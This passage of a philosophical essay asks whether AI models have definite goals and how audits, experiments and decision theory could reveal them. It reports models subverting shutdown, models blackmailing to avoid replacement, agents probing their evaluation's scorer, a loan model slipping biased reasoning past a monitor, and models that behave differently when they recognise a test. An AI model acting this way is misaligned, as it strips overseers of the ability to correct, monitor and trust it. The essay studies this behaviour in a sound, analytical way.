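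Even a perfect key would cover only planted goals. Researchers who plant a goal choose one that fits in a sentence and train the model specifically for it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make a behaviour easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely, and Kocher and colleagues report the view that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to detect. Whatever goal the invented assistant has came from long, varied training that rewarded helpfulness, approval and high scores together. There may well be a fact about whether a model is promoting Lunaria Mousse but none about whether the assistant's goal is H or S.

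A goal reductionist can accept all these results too, because a tendency to talk up a dessert is a pattern in behaviour, and people can overlook patterns. The audits are therefore good evidence that there is sometimes something to find, but much weaker evidence that what the auditors found was an inner objective.

### Survival or unfinished maths?

Researchers can sometimes tell apart possible motives that nobody deliberately gave a model. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky AI behaviour, gave models simple problems to solve and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. They may have wanted to survive, or only to finish the task.

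In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out which, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to run a command to receive each maths problem and could submit its answers only after the last one. On its third request, it received a warning that the next request would trigger a shutdown, so complying meant leaving the task unfinished. The researchers counted anything other than an immediate further request as non-compliance, even a quick look at the files. They then varied the instructions and the timing, running 1,000 episodes of each version.

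| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same precedence, but shutdown means that a newer model replaces this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

A model whose main goal is survival should resist shutdown most when it would be wiped and replaced, and should resist both before and after the maths is done. A model whose goal is to finish the maths should allow shutdown once its instructions rank shutdown above the maths, or once it has submitted its answers. Gemini behaved as if its goal was to finish. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown when the instructions were clarified to give it priority, in tests of 500 samples.

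Gemini's written reasoning also supported this. When it failed to comply despite a warning, it would write that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those episodes, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle, so some of its resistance may have come from treating the situation as a game.

The experiment is evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions in this setting. The researchers acknowledge that the model could still have a mild preference for staying on. One critic argued that the model may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but give priority to following an explicit instruction. Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Still, one of the researchers behind the original experiments later wrote that both sides agreed that the main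 cause was something like a drive to complete tasks.

Removing the conflict doesn't always stop the behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and faced replacement by a model with the same aims. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup, but could not say how much each contributed.

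For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, examining the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. One of them, writing in Planned Obsolescence, describes the investigation as concerning "behavior and motivations". According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded that the agents were trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, so they treated the motive as something that evidence could uncover.

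### Tests that a model can recognise

Changing the instructions separates two motives only if they lead to different conduct in a situation that researchers can create. Santos-Grueiro proves what follows if they never do. Let T be the set of interactions that a round of tests can produce, and let *z* be any signal that tends to accompany testing, such as a telltale phrase in the prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

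- T is finite, and the evaluator sees only behaviour in T.
- The hypotheses under consideration include models whose behaviour depends on *z*.
- Two of the hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on how the model behaves throughout T and disagree about its behaviour elsewhere.

Now take an interaction *h* in which the evaluator supplies inputs *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, and the model gives responses *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. If *z* takes separate values, the probability of *h* under θ is

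*P*_θ(*h*) = Σ_*z* *P*(*z* | test) · Π_*i* *P*(*o*_*i* | *h*_*i*−1) · π_θ(*a*_*i* | *h*_*i*−1, *o*_*i*, *z*)

where *h*_*i*−1 is the conversation before step *i*. The first factor is the probability of the signal during a test, the next is the probability of the evaluator's input, and π_θ is the probability of the model's response. Only π_θ depends on the hypothesis, and within T it is the same for θ′. The two hypotheses therefore give every possible test result the same probability, and no way of scoring the results can tell them apart.

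The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that such a pair exists. It would hold even for a model that could not recognise tests, provided that T included none of the situations in which the hypotheses disagree. If a model can recognise tests, adding more of them is less useful, because the model could answer the same question one way for an evaluator and another way for a user.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere, while another avoids it only where guardrails are dense and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

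Even before anyone removed a guardrail, the two agents differed in how they would act without it. The theorem therefore limits what an evaluator can learn from behaviour in T, but it does not affect which hypothesis is true. It also does not rule out other kinds of evidence, such as evidence from the model's parameters.

There is a more hopeful result in the same paper, which limits how far a model's conduct in tests can differ from its conduct in use:

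*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

*V* is the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any set of responses. *I* measures how much the model's observations reveal about which setting it is in. If they reveal nothing, *I* is 0 and the model must behave the same way in both. But the limit loosens quickly as *I* rises. When the two settings are equally likely, *I* is about 0.69 for a model that can always tell them apart. When *I* is only 0.02, the formula allows a gap of 20 percentage points. Developers who want to learn about a model's goal from its behaviour therefore have a strong reason to make tests hard to recognise.

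Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to print a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. The model labeled every new prompt correctly when the announcement used the exact wording from training. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the announcements, the model printed "refuse" in 458 of 1,440 evaluation cases and 501 of 1,440 deployment cases. It printed "comply" once across both sets and gave no valid label in the remaining cases. The model had learned something much more closely tied to particular words than the rule behind its training labels, "refuse under evaluation, comply in deployment."

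### Coarse goals and fine ones

Prasanna and colleagues measured how often an AI auditor could identify a planted behaviour exactly, rather than just its general topic. For each of 14 AuditBench models, they trained a fresh copy of Llama to imitate it. The auditor read a sample of a model's answers and described the hidden behaviour in its own words, and a judge that knew the planted behaviour graded the description. When instructions pressed the models to state a goal, the auditor could identify at least the topic from three answers in 78% of trials with the imitators and 38% with the originals. Even with 50 answers, it identified the exact behaviour in only 49% of trials with the imitators and 62% with the originals.

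One of the original models had learned to advocate for animal welfare and to withhold information from users who might harm animals. The auditor typically reported the advocacy in its imitator but not the withholding. Perhaps the imitator did withhold information and the auditor missed it. Or perhaps it had learned only the advocacy, in which case the auditor was right and the answer key, written for the original, was wrong about the imitator. We could test this by asking the imitator for information that might be used to hurt an animal. If its response settles the question, then there was a fact about this part of its goal that we had not yet found.

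Coarse attributions are easier to settle because rival ones predict different behaviour in many situations. H and S do so whenever an automatic test contains a mistake, and survival and task completion did so once the maths was done. Such experiments give good reason to think that some coarse questions about goals have answers. But an attribution can be so coarse that it excludes almost nothing. Prasanna and colleagues remark that the vague goal their auditor found in models with nothing planted could plausibly apply to most models.

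Fine-grained attributions raise a different difficulty. For example, it is unclear whether a user who asks for a roast chicken recipe counts as someone who might harm animals. If the animal-welfare model supplies the recipe, its goal may make an exception for cooking, its goal may be to prevent cruelty rather than harm, or it may have failed to act on its goal. Its dispositions determine how it responds to recipe requests but, as with the assistant's bad tax advice, they may not determine which responses count as failures. The parameters might determine this, but none of these audits extracted so precise a standard from them.

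H also covers more than one finer goal. An assistant can help people by giving them what they ask for or by giving them what would leave them better off, and an experiment that rules out S leaves both possibilities open. Further experiments could separate some of these finer goals, but the audits don't guarantee that only one would remain.

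## What speaks for there being no fact about a model's goal?

Suppose researchers run every experiment they can think of on the invented assistant and rule out S, the goal of scoring well with the grader. They may still be unable to tell whether it aims to give people what they ask for or what would leave them better off. Goal realists expect something inside the network to determine which goal it has. Several philosophers and AI researchers doubt that anything does, and not only because testing is limited. Some of their arguments would mean there is no fact about which goal the assistant has, while others show only that one kind of evidence can't reveal it.

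### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Belrose and Pope (2024) write in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that "there is no true underlying goal that an AI has". On this reductionist view, training gives a network a collection of rules of thumb that different contexts switch on, and people may find it convenient to describe the network as having a goal.

They were responding to an argument by Joe Carlsmith about scheming, where a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith reasoned that a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal and still earn high reward, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and other things equal we should expect training to produce one. He preferred a hazier version of the argument, that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with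 a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight.

Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument with a parody of it. Researchers trained a network on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to memorise its training problems without learning to add. But such networks do learn to add. Readers of the essay replied that weighting the count by simplicity avoids this objection, because the weighted count also predicts that networks will generalise.

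That dispute is about which goals training is likely to produce. Whether models have goals at all matters to it because someone might agree that counting behaviours is a mistake and still want to count goals. Counting goals would make sense if a model had what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that achieves goals, so that changing the slot's contents would make the same machinery pursue a new goal. Carlsmith says some analyses seem to assume this picture. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to build such a slot. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules, and machinery that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that its present goal never uses.

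They add that even a system with an explicit inner objective need not pursue it in any interesting sense. In their example, a hospital planner gets *N* possible plans for an operation from a language model, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. What the planner does depends on the language model's proposals as well as on the classifier. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and that the classifier rates this plan the least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If *N* is 10, the plan turns up about 0.1% of the time, and the system appears to plan surgery cautiously. If *N* is 100,000, the plan turns up almost every time, and the system almost never chooses to operate. Even then, the system wouldn't blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery,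 though that might also prevent lawsuits, because the classifier learned from historical plans and there is no reason to expect it to give blackmail an extreme score.

The example shows that finding a part that scores outcomes doesn't tell us that the whole system pursues what the engineers meant that part to measure. The CoinRun agent, whose critic valued the wall that its actor ran through, is a real case of this. But a realist can say that the hospital planner has the goal of getting a low score from the classifier, and that "avoiding lawsuits" was only ever a label for that score. Everyone in this argument knows exactly how the planner works. They disagree about whether "goal" should name the scoring rule or the system's overall tendency, which is semantic indecision rather than a lack of facts about the planner.

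Belrose and Pope specify in a footnote that they take goals to supervene on behaviour, meaning that an agent's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible scenario. If that is right, a model's complete dispositions fix whatever goal it has. H and S lead the assistant to write different programs when the automatic test is faulty, so even for a reductionist there can be a fact about which of them describes the assistant better, though perhaps nobody has found it. Belrose and Pope also treat scheming as either present or absent when they estimate its probability at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

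Under reductionism, therefore, a model's goal is unsettled only where two attributions summarise all of its dispositions equally well. For example, an assistant might point out flaws to engineers and flatter an equal number of novelists. "It helps people, except novelists" and "it seeks approval, except from engineers" are equally compact summaries, and for a reductionist there is no further fact that could decide between them.

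A frog snaps at flies, but in a pond where small black dots are nearly always flies, a frog that aimed at black dots would eat just as well, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that goals had to be definite, and that there must still be a fact about which aim the frog has. He turned this into an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who replied that goals with precise contents can't exist in the physical world because real representations are always fuzzy.

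However, a fuzzy goal is still a goal, and it can rule things out. The frog may be aiming at nothing more definite than flies-or-dots, but it is certainly not looking for a mate. Similarly, the assistant's goal could be blurred between two kinds of help and still exclude S. The worry Carlsmith raises depends only on a coarse fact of this kind, because a model that would turn on its overseers if it could get away with it has different dispositions from one that would not, however blurred its ultimate aims.

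### The same conduct under opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we can infer nothing about an agent's goal from its behaviour alone, even if we know all of that behaviour. Belrose and Pope assume that we could infer a good deal. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that try to learn what humans want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

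They divide an agent into two parts, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy, π, covering every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's competence, along with its biases and blunders. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if

*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy π completely, so watching the agent longer would add no information. The observer then has to infer the reward function *R* from π.

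Take the assistant faced with the business plan that has a fatal flaw, and allow it only two actions. It can point out the flaw or praise the plan. It always points out the flaw. At least three pairs are compatible with that:

| Planner | Reward for pointing out the flaw | Reward for praise | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
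| Perverse | −1 | 1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Points out the flaw, whatever the rewards are |

In the first case the assistant wants to be honest and succeeds. In the second it wants to flatter the user and always fails. In the third it has no preference and acts by reflex. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, is 0 for the rational and indifferent pairs and 2 for the perverse pair, the largest possible in this example.

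Observing an agent in more situations doesn't settle what its goal is. Any policy fits a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, paired with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. It equally fits the negative of that reward function, paired with a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward. A planner that ignores rewards and just follows the policy fits any reward function, so every reward function is compatible with every policy. This ambiguity is worse than the more familiar ones in inferring rewards. Reward functions that differ only in scale express the same preferences, and if they differ in an untried environment, one can test the agent there. Here, the ambiguity remains even after the observer has seen what the agent does in every situation.

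The natural response is that the perverse assistant is a silly hypothesis and that we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity *K* of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One can obtain the policy from any compatible pair by a very short step, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy:

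*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*₁

Here *c*₁ is the length of the instruction "apply *p* to *R*". One can also build the indifferent pair from the policy by a short step, by writing a planner that outputs π whatever it receives and adding a reward of zero:

*K*(indifferent pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*₂

So the indifferent pair is at most *c*₁ + *c*₂ longer than the simplest possible pair. The perverse pair needs only two extra minus signs.

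The argument applies even to a truly goal-directed agent. The shortest way to describe what such an agent does may be to describe its goal and let a planner work out the rest, but the indifferent pair can contain that same description. It runs the same short program, and the output counts as a reflex instead of the pursuit of a goal.

The interpretation we would give of a person is probably longer than any of these, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how big the mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Separating what those people wanted from how they went wrong requires quantifying their errors. Similarly, interpreting the assistant that gives bad tax advice as wanting to help but being poor at tax requires specifying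 where its incompetence begins, while the indifferent pair just lists the assistant's answers about tax. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the intended interpretation is longer as a conjecture. They also admit that the whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the intended interpretation is a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make simplicity favor the intended interpretation, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself.

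What would help is an assumption about the planner. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, choosing better actions more often but not always:

*P*(action) ∝ exp(β · *R*(action))

Suppose the assistant points out the flaw 88% of the time and praises the plan 12% of the time. The difference between the two rewards is then ln(0.88/0.12)/β, or about 2/β, so honesty is worth 2 more than flattery if β = 1 and 2 less if β = −1. We get the size of the difference from the observations, but we have to assume that β is positive to conclude that honesty is worth more. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because these define what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

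Noisy rationality is too crude by itself because it treats errors as random. If an assistant regularly gave bad tax advice, we would conclude that it wanted to. Other researchers have built particular biases into the planner, such as short-sightedness, or have started from noisy rationality and let the planner adapt to systematic mistakes.

The argument so far concerns only behaviour, and an agent's internal workings may provide more evidence about its goal. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only with the two remaining tens, but he has been betting as though he has them. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think she will win, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. Suppose we can read the program that Alice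 is running. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if the chance is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner, and calls if the chance is below a half. Both programs call, but the first looks like the program of someone who wants money, and the second like that of someone who wants to lose.

So the theorem shows that even a complete record of behaviour does not determine the goal. The answer at the second step of the four-step test is therefore no, and the third step remains open. Reading the answer off the inner workings is also difficult, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, because we have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that. A programmer labelled Alice's variables, but the numbers in a trained network have no labels.

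The theorem leaves a model's goal unsettled only if we also accept the reductionist premise that only behaviour counts. But a reductionist can still reject the perverse interpretation of the assistant, because something that reliably does the opposite of what it wants violates the principle that agents tend to take the means to their goals. An engineer has to add this principle to a learning algorithm by hand, but on an interpretationist view it is part of what having a goal is. Which interpretations are admissible depends on which other principles have the same standing. Such principles probably rule out the extreme pairs, but it is harder to rule out either reading of the tax adviser, who may be helpful but incompetent, or selectively unhelpful.

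### An interpreter who knows every physical fact

Interpretationists need their principles to pick out a best interpretation, or at least a few that hardly differ. *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, by Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, examines the most developed attempt to show that they do, which comes from the philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson. They imagined a radical interpreter, an ideally rational being who knows all the physical facts about an agent and tries to deduce what she believes and desires, without being told what her words mean. If the deduction is possible, the physical facts determine the mental ones.

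The attempt relies on representation theorems from decision theory, the study of how choices depend on beliefs and desires. According to such a theorem, if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, they can be represented by a probability function and a utility function. The probabilities stand for how strongly the agent believes things, and the utilities for how much she wants them. If having certain beliefs and desires is nothing more than being representable in this way, an interpreter who knows Karla's preferences can calculate her beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem has at least one of three defects: it allows conflicting interpretations, no real agent satisfies its axioms, or it requires information that the interpreter can't get from the physical facts.

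Lewis and Davidson both used the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, whose axioms are fairly mild. Its defect is that preferences fix only the product of probability and utility. Consider two things the assistant might care about, that the user's report is finished tonight and that the user is pleased. The numbers in this example are invented, with a certainty given utility 0:

| | Probability of finished report | Utility | Probability of pleased user | Utility |
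|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Second interpretation | 0.48 | 0.167 | 0.56 | 0.375 |

The second row comes from the first by multiplying each probability by (1 + utility) and dividing each utility by the same amount, so the products stay at 0.08 and 0.21. If we do this for everything the assistant cares about, and every utility is above −1, the two interpretations imply exactly the same preferences. But in the first interpretation the assistant thinks the report is more likely to be finished than the user is to be pleased, and in the second it thinks the opposite.

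Stronger axioms can remove the ambiguity. Leonard Savage's theory requires that, for every possible consequence, some act produces it whatever happens. A later version needs only two such acts, but the agent must still have an attitude to an act that has the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, and it would be strange if having desires required a view about one.

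One can instead give the interpreter more information about the agent. James Joyce's theory adds a basic fact about which of two things the agent believes more strongly, but that is what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley's theory adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer to learn that if dinner is chicken there will be white wine, rather than that if it is beef there will be beer. She can show by choosing that she prefers chicken and wine to beef and beer, but no choice could reveal which conditional she prefers.

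Jeffrey's theory is less of a problem for determining a model's goal than it sounds. In both rows of the table, the assistant wants the user to be pleased more than it wants the report to be finished. The strengths of its desires change between the rows, and its beliefs change a good deal, but the order of its preferences stays the same because the interpreter started from those preferences. The more serious problem is the earlier step of inferring preferences from physical behaviour. Davidson proposed presenting the agent with pairs of sentences and seeing which one she would rather have true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it puzzling how the interpreter could tell whether she picks a sentence because she believes it or because she wants it to be true. Similarly, a chatbot that picks "your plan is sound" over "your plan has a flaw" might think the plan is sound, or it might want the user's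 approval.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume from the start that there is a fact about what Karla believes and desires, so they conclude from these results that interpretationists have failed to explain it, not that her desires are unsettled. Someone more confident of interpretationism than of that assumption could argue instead that if the best principles of interpretation allow several interpretations, and there is nothing more to having a goal than being best interpreted as having it, then the goal is to that extent unsettled.

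Lewis and Davidson both anticipated this. Lewis was willing to accept indeterminacy where the agent really is confused, as a compulsive thief may be about what he wants. If the principles left more open than that, he thought we hadn't yet found all of them. Davidson was less troubled by indeterminacy and compared rival interpretations to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Centigrade. The comparison works for changes of scale, but the warmer of two rooms is the same on both scales, while the two interpretations in the table differ on which of two events the assistant thinks more likely.

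People who attribute beliefs and desires to chatbots don't usually require those states to have unique numerical strengths. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, hold that a system has a mental state to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that state. Programmers often model coding assistants this way. When an assistant keeps using the wrong tool, they say that it thinks the project is set up differently, correct the prompt and get better code. On this view, the attribution is justified because it helps predict what the assistant will do, even if different strengths of belief and desire would give the same prediction.

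This kind of defence can also draw on what models write. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the view that a model is like a photocopier, passing on meanings that people put into the text. They find it surprisingly defensible, even for new sentences. The view has more trouble when a model introduces a new name for a new thing, since no human author had already given the name that meaning. Crediting the model with an intention to refer to the thing removes the difficulty, and an interpretationist can do so if that explains the model's behaviour well.

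Other defenders look for more constraints, as Lewis recommended. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. To answer the first question, they draw on several philosophical theories of what makes an inner state represent something, including its causal connections and the information it carries. Such facts could rule out interpretations that preferences alone leave open. But these facts belong to the third step of the test, and Friedman and Duede's doubts about current techniques for finding such inner states apply to them.

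### Shifting roles and shifting measures

The arguments so far apply equally to a person, a frog or a chatbot, but Smith and colleagues think language models raise further difficulties. We explain an animal's behaviour by a belief and a desire, and if we know two of these three things, we can often work out the third. An animal's desires are seldom in doubt, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. We are unsure of both a language model's desires and its beliefs. In a plain conversation, the model also does little besides talk, so we can't easily catch its actions contradicting its words.

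Role-play makes it harder to say what a model's goal is. In one honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. There has been a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all the documents were safe. But it also described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins, so it seems to have been writing fiction and may not have intended to deceive anyone.

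In some cases a model's motive is merely unknown, and more evidence can help. When the researchers told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always identified as Gemini again. But when another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to talk out of this. The researchers suggest that this prompt had changed what it believed about itself. Follow-up questions can thus show that two similar-looking prompts have different effects. In another case, a model that reviewed loan applications learned to favour certain nationalities without mentioning them, which got it past a monitor. Smith and colleagues say that it might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or might just have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. They expect the second and call for further investigation.

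They do allow for something more radical in a footnote. Several attributions may predict the same behaviour wherever it matters to us, in which case perhaps no "ground truth" makes one of them right. Their example is a person who arrives at the office and realises that the keycard is at home. This person might be said to believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, on some flat surface, or in a coat pocket, but the belief may not be that specific. If so, its exact content is unsettled, in the same harmless way as the frog's target. This supports a limit on how finely we can specify a model's goal, but it gives no reason to think that the choice between H and S is unsettled, since those predict different behaviour in a situation we care about.

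Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take the point about specificity further. A mouse heading for cheese in a maze might want that piece or any piece, and might or might not still want it if it had to wait until tomorrow. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be made more specific by adding another condition, and there is no general method for telling which version the mouse has. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system and can't be considered objective.

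Part of their case concerns one such measure, on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises for that goal. Suppose that a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Every path is then equally good for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole, so we can't distinguish that mouse from one wandering at random. Whether the measure gives a sensible answer here depends on how one formalises the mouse's choices. This is a good reason to distrust a number reported without its assumptions. But a quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A train passenger is still relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. If two measures of goal-directedness disagree about the assistant because they count different things as its options,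 the remedy is to specify which options one means.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a network would reveal its goal, because the same goal may take a different form in every network that has it. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not directly encode goals, though they grant that the choice of classifier could explain the result.

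The experiment is weak evidence that there is no fact about a model's goal. Each of those networks had learned a definite task, and the researchers knew which. The two tasks used different data, so anyone could probably have told the networks apart by running them on examples, even though the classifier could not. The result supports the more modest claim that a single reading of a network's weights may not reveal its goal. Similarly, an audit that fails to find a planted objective doesn't show that nobody planted one.

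The observation that a goal may lie partly outside the system is more interesting. A mouse that responds only to yellow things may still be looking for cheese, because the yellow things in its surroundings are cheese. If it moved to a house full of lemons, what it is looking for might depend on whether we count its old surroundings or its new ones. The same question arises for an assistant that learned to help one group of users and now works for another. More facts about the network won't resolve it, but deciding which history matters to the assistant's goal might.

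Rajcic and Søgaard are comfortable with researchers using goal attributions as rough tools if they state their assumptions. They themselves prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals the systems have.

### Twenty questions with no answer

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described a case in which a question about what a model has in mind plainly seems to have no answer. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot says it has thought of something, and answers yes when asked whether the object is in the kitchen and whether it is made of metal. The player gives up, and the chatbot says the object was a whisk. With a chatbot, unlike a human opponent, the player can go back and request the last reply again. This time the chatbot may say the object was a ladle, which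 fits the earlier answers just as well.

When the player has the chatbot generate its last reply again, the conversation up to that point and the state the network computes from it stay the same. Only the random draw that picks the word changes. A state that leads to "whisk" on one draw and "ladle" on the next doesn't determine which object the chatbot will name. Unless the chatbot had settled on one object and then ignored that choice, there is no correct answer to which object it had in mind while it answered the questions.

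Researchers could check whether the model made a choice and then ignored it. They would start many copies of the conversation from the same point in the game and ask each copy about a different object. A player who had chosen honestly would say yes to exactly one object, so over a complete list of objects that don't overlap, the probabilities of a yes should add up to 1. If they add up to 0.2 or to 3, no single choice is governing the answers. Researchers could also search the network's activations for a pattern that predicts the object it will name. A model that writes "whisk" in private notes before it replies, and can still see those notes on later turns, has chosen in much the same way as a person who writes the word on a slip of paper.

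This argument does lead to the conclusion that the matter is unsettled, rather than just unknown. It doesn't assume that only behaviour matters, because the absence of a choice is a fact about the whole system. It also shows that a model can fluently report something false about its own state ("I've thought of something") without concealing anything.

It is less clear how much this shows about goals. The chatbot has to choose its object afresh in each game and doesn't need to do so until the end. A goal of the model's own, if it has one, would be in its parameters, which are shaped by long training and stay the same between conversations, so we should expect it to show up as a stable tendency. An assistant that points out the flaw in 97 of 100 fresh conversations, however the user words the request, differs from the undecided player because it has the same inclination each time. An assistant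 that does so in 50 of 100, with the random draw making the difference, is much more like that player. There is a fact about its probabilities, but there may be no further fact about whether it is really the honest kind or the flattering kind, just as there was none about whether the object was really the whisk.

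## If the candidate goals fit the same behaviour, does it matter which is right?

The idea of an unsettled goal faces a dilemma. Suppose an assistant's goal could be either helping the user (H) or winning the user's approval (A). If H and A predict different behaviour in some situation, what the assistant would do there seems to settle which goal it has, so the goal was unknown rather than unsettled. If they predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, it doesn't seem to matter which is right, because the answer makes no difference to what happens to anyone.

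Conduct here has to include what the model would do as well as what it does. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, imagines a walker who glimpses a rabbit in long grass, gives no sign of it and soon forgets. The walker did believe there was a rabbit, if only because the walker would have told a rabbit hunter who turned up a moment later. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists and philosophers who reduce beliefs and desires to dispositions agree that what counts is how an agent is disposed to act. The dilemma is hardest for these two groups, because a goal realist can say that an inner state is worth knowing about even if it makes no difference to conduct.

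### Two patterns in the same noise

The dilemma assumes that a wrong prediction counts decisively against an attribution. But people go on believing that a doctor wants to cure her patients after she has forgotten a test result. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes this tolerance of error central to its account of belief and desire.

Dennett describes a program that prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white, which produces five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Someone could send the result dot by dot, using 900 bits, or send the rule and a list of exceptions. Dennett counts the pattern as real if there is a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

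Two people, Jones and Brown, can find different patterns in the same series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with fewer errors. If both bet on the next dot and allow for their error rates, both can get rich, and there may be no grounds for saying that only one is right.

Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett argues, Brown's interpretation is not necessarily better, because he may have made wrong predictions elsewhere, such as whether she would order steak or lobster. Each may keep being right where the other is wrong, with no pattern that either could use to improve. In that case, Dennett says, "nothing deeper would settle the issue". He thinks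 Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Centigrade leaves out this possibility, because the two temperature scales never lead to different predictions.

Interpreters can't dismiss every failure as noise. If Brown has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, his interpretation is wrong. But some interpretations might avoid such implausible claims and still conflict.

### A tie in 1,000 situations

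Suppose that the assistant could only ever face 1,000 situations, each with two options, and that researchers know what it would do in all of them. (The numbers are invented.)

| Situations | H predicts the choice | A predicts the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 880 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | Yes | No |
| 60 | No | Yes |

H and A each fit 940 of the assistant's 1,000 choices. Someone who favours H has to count the other 60 as mistakes, in which the assistant meant to help but slipped into flattery, while someone who favours A has to count a different 60 as mistakes, in which it meant to please but said something unwelcome. All of the assistant's dispositions are already known, and in the 120 situations where the two goals disagree, it is disposed to follow H in 60 and A in the other 60.

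Both patterns are also real by Dennett's test. Recording the choices one by one takes 1,000 bits. Identifying 60 exceptions among 1,000 situations takes about

log₂ (1000 choose 60) ≈ 323 bits

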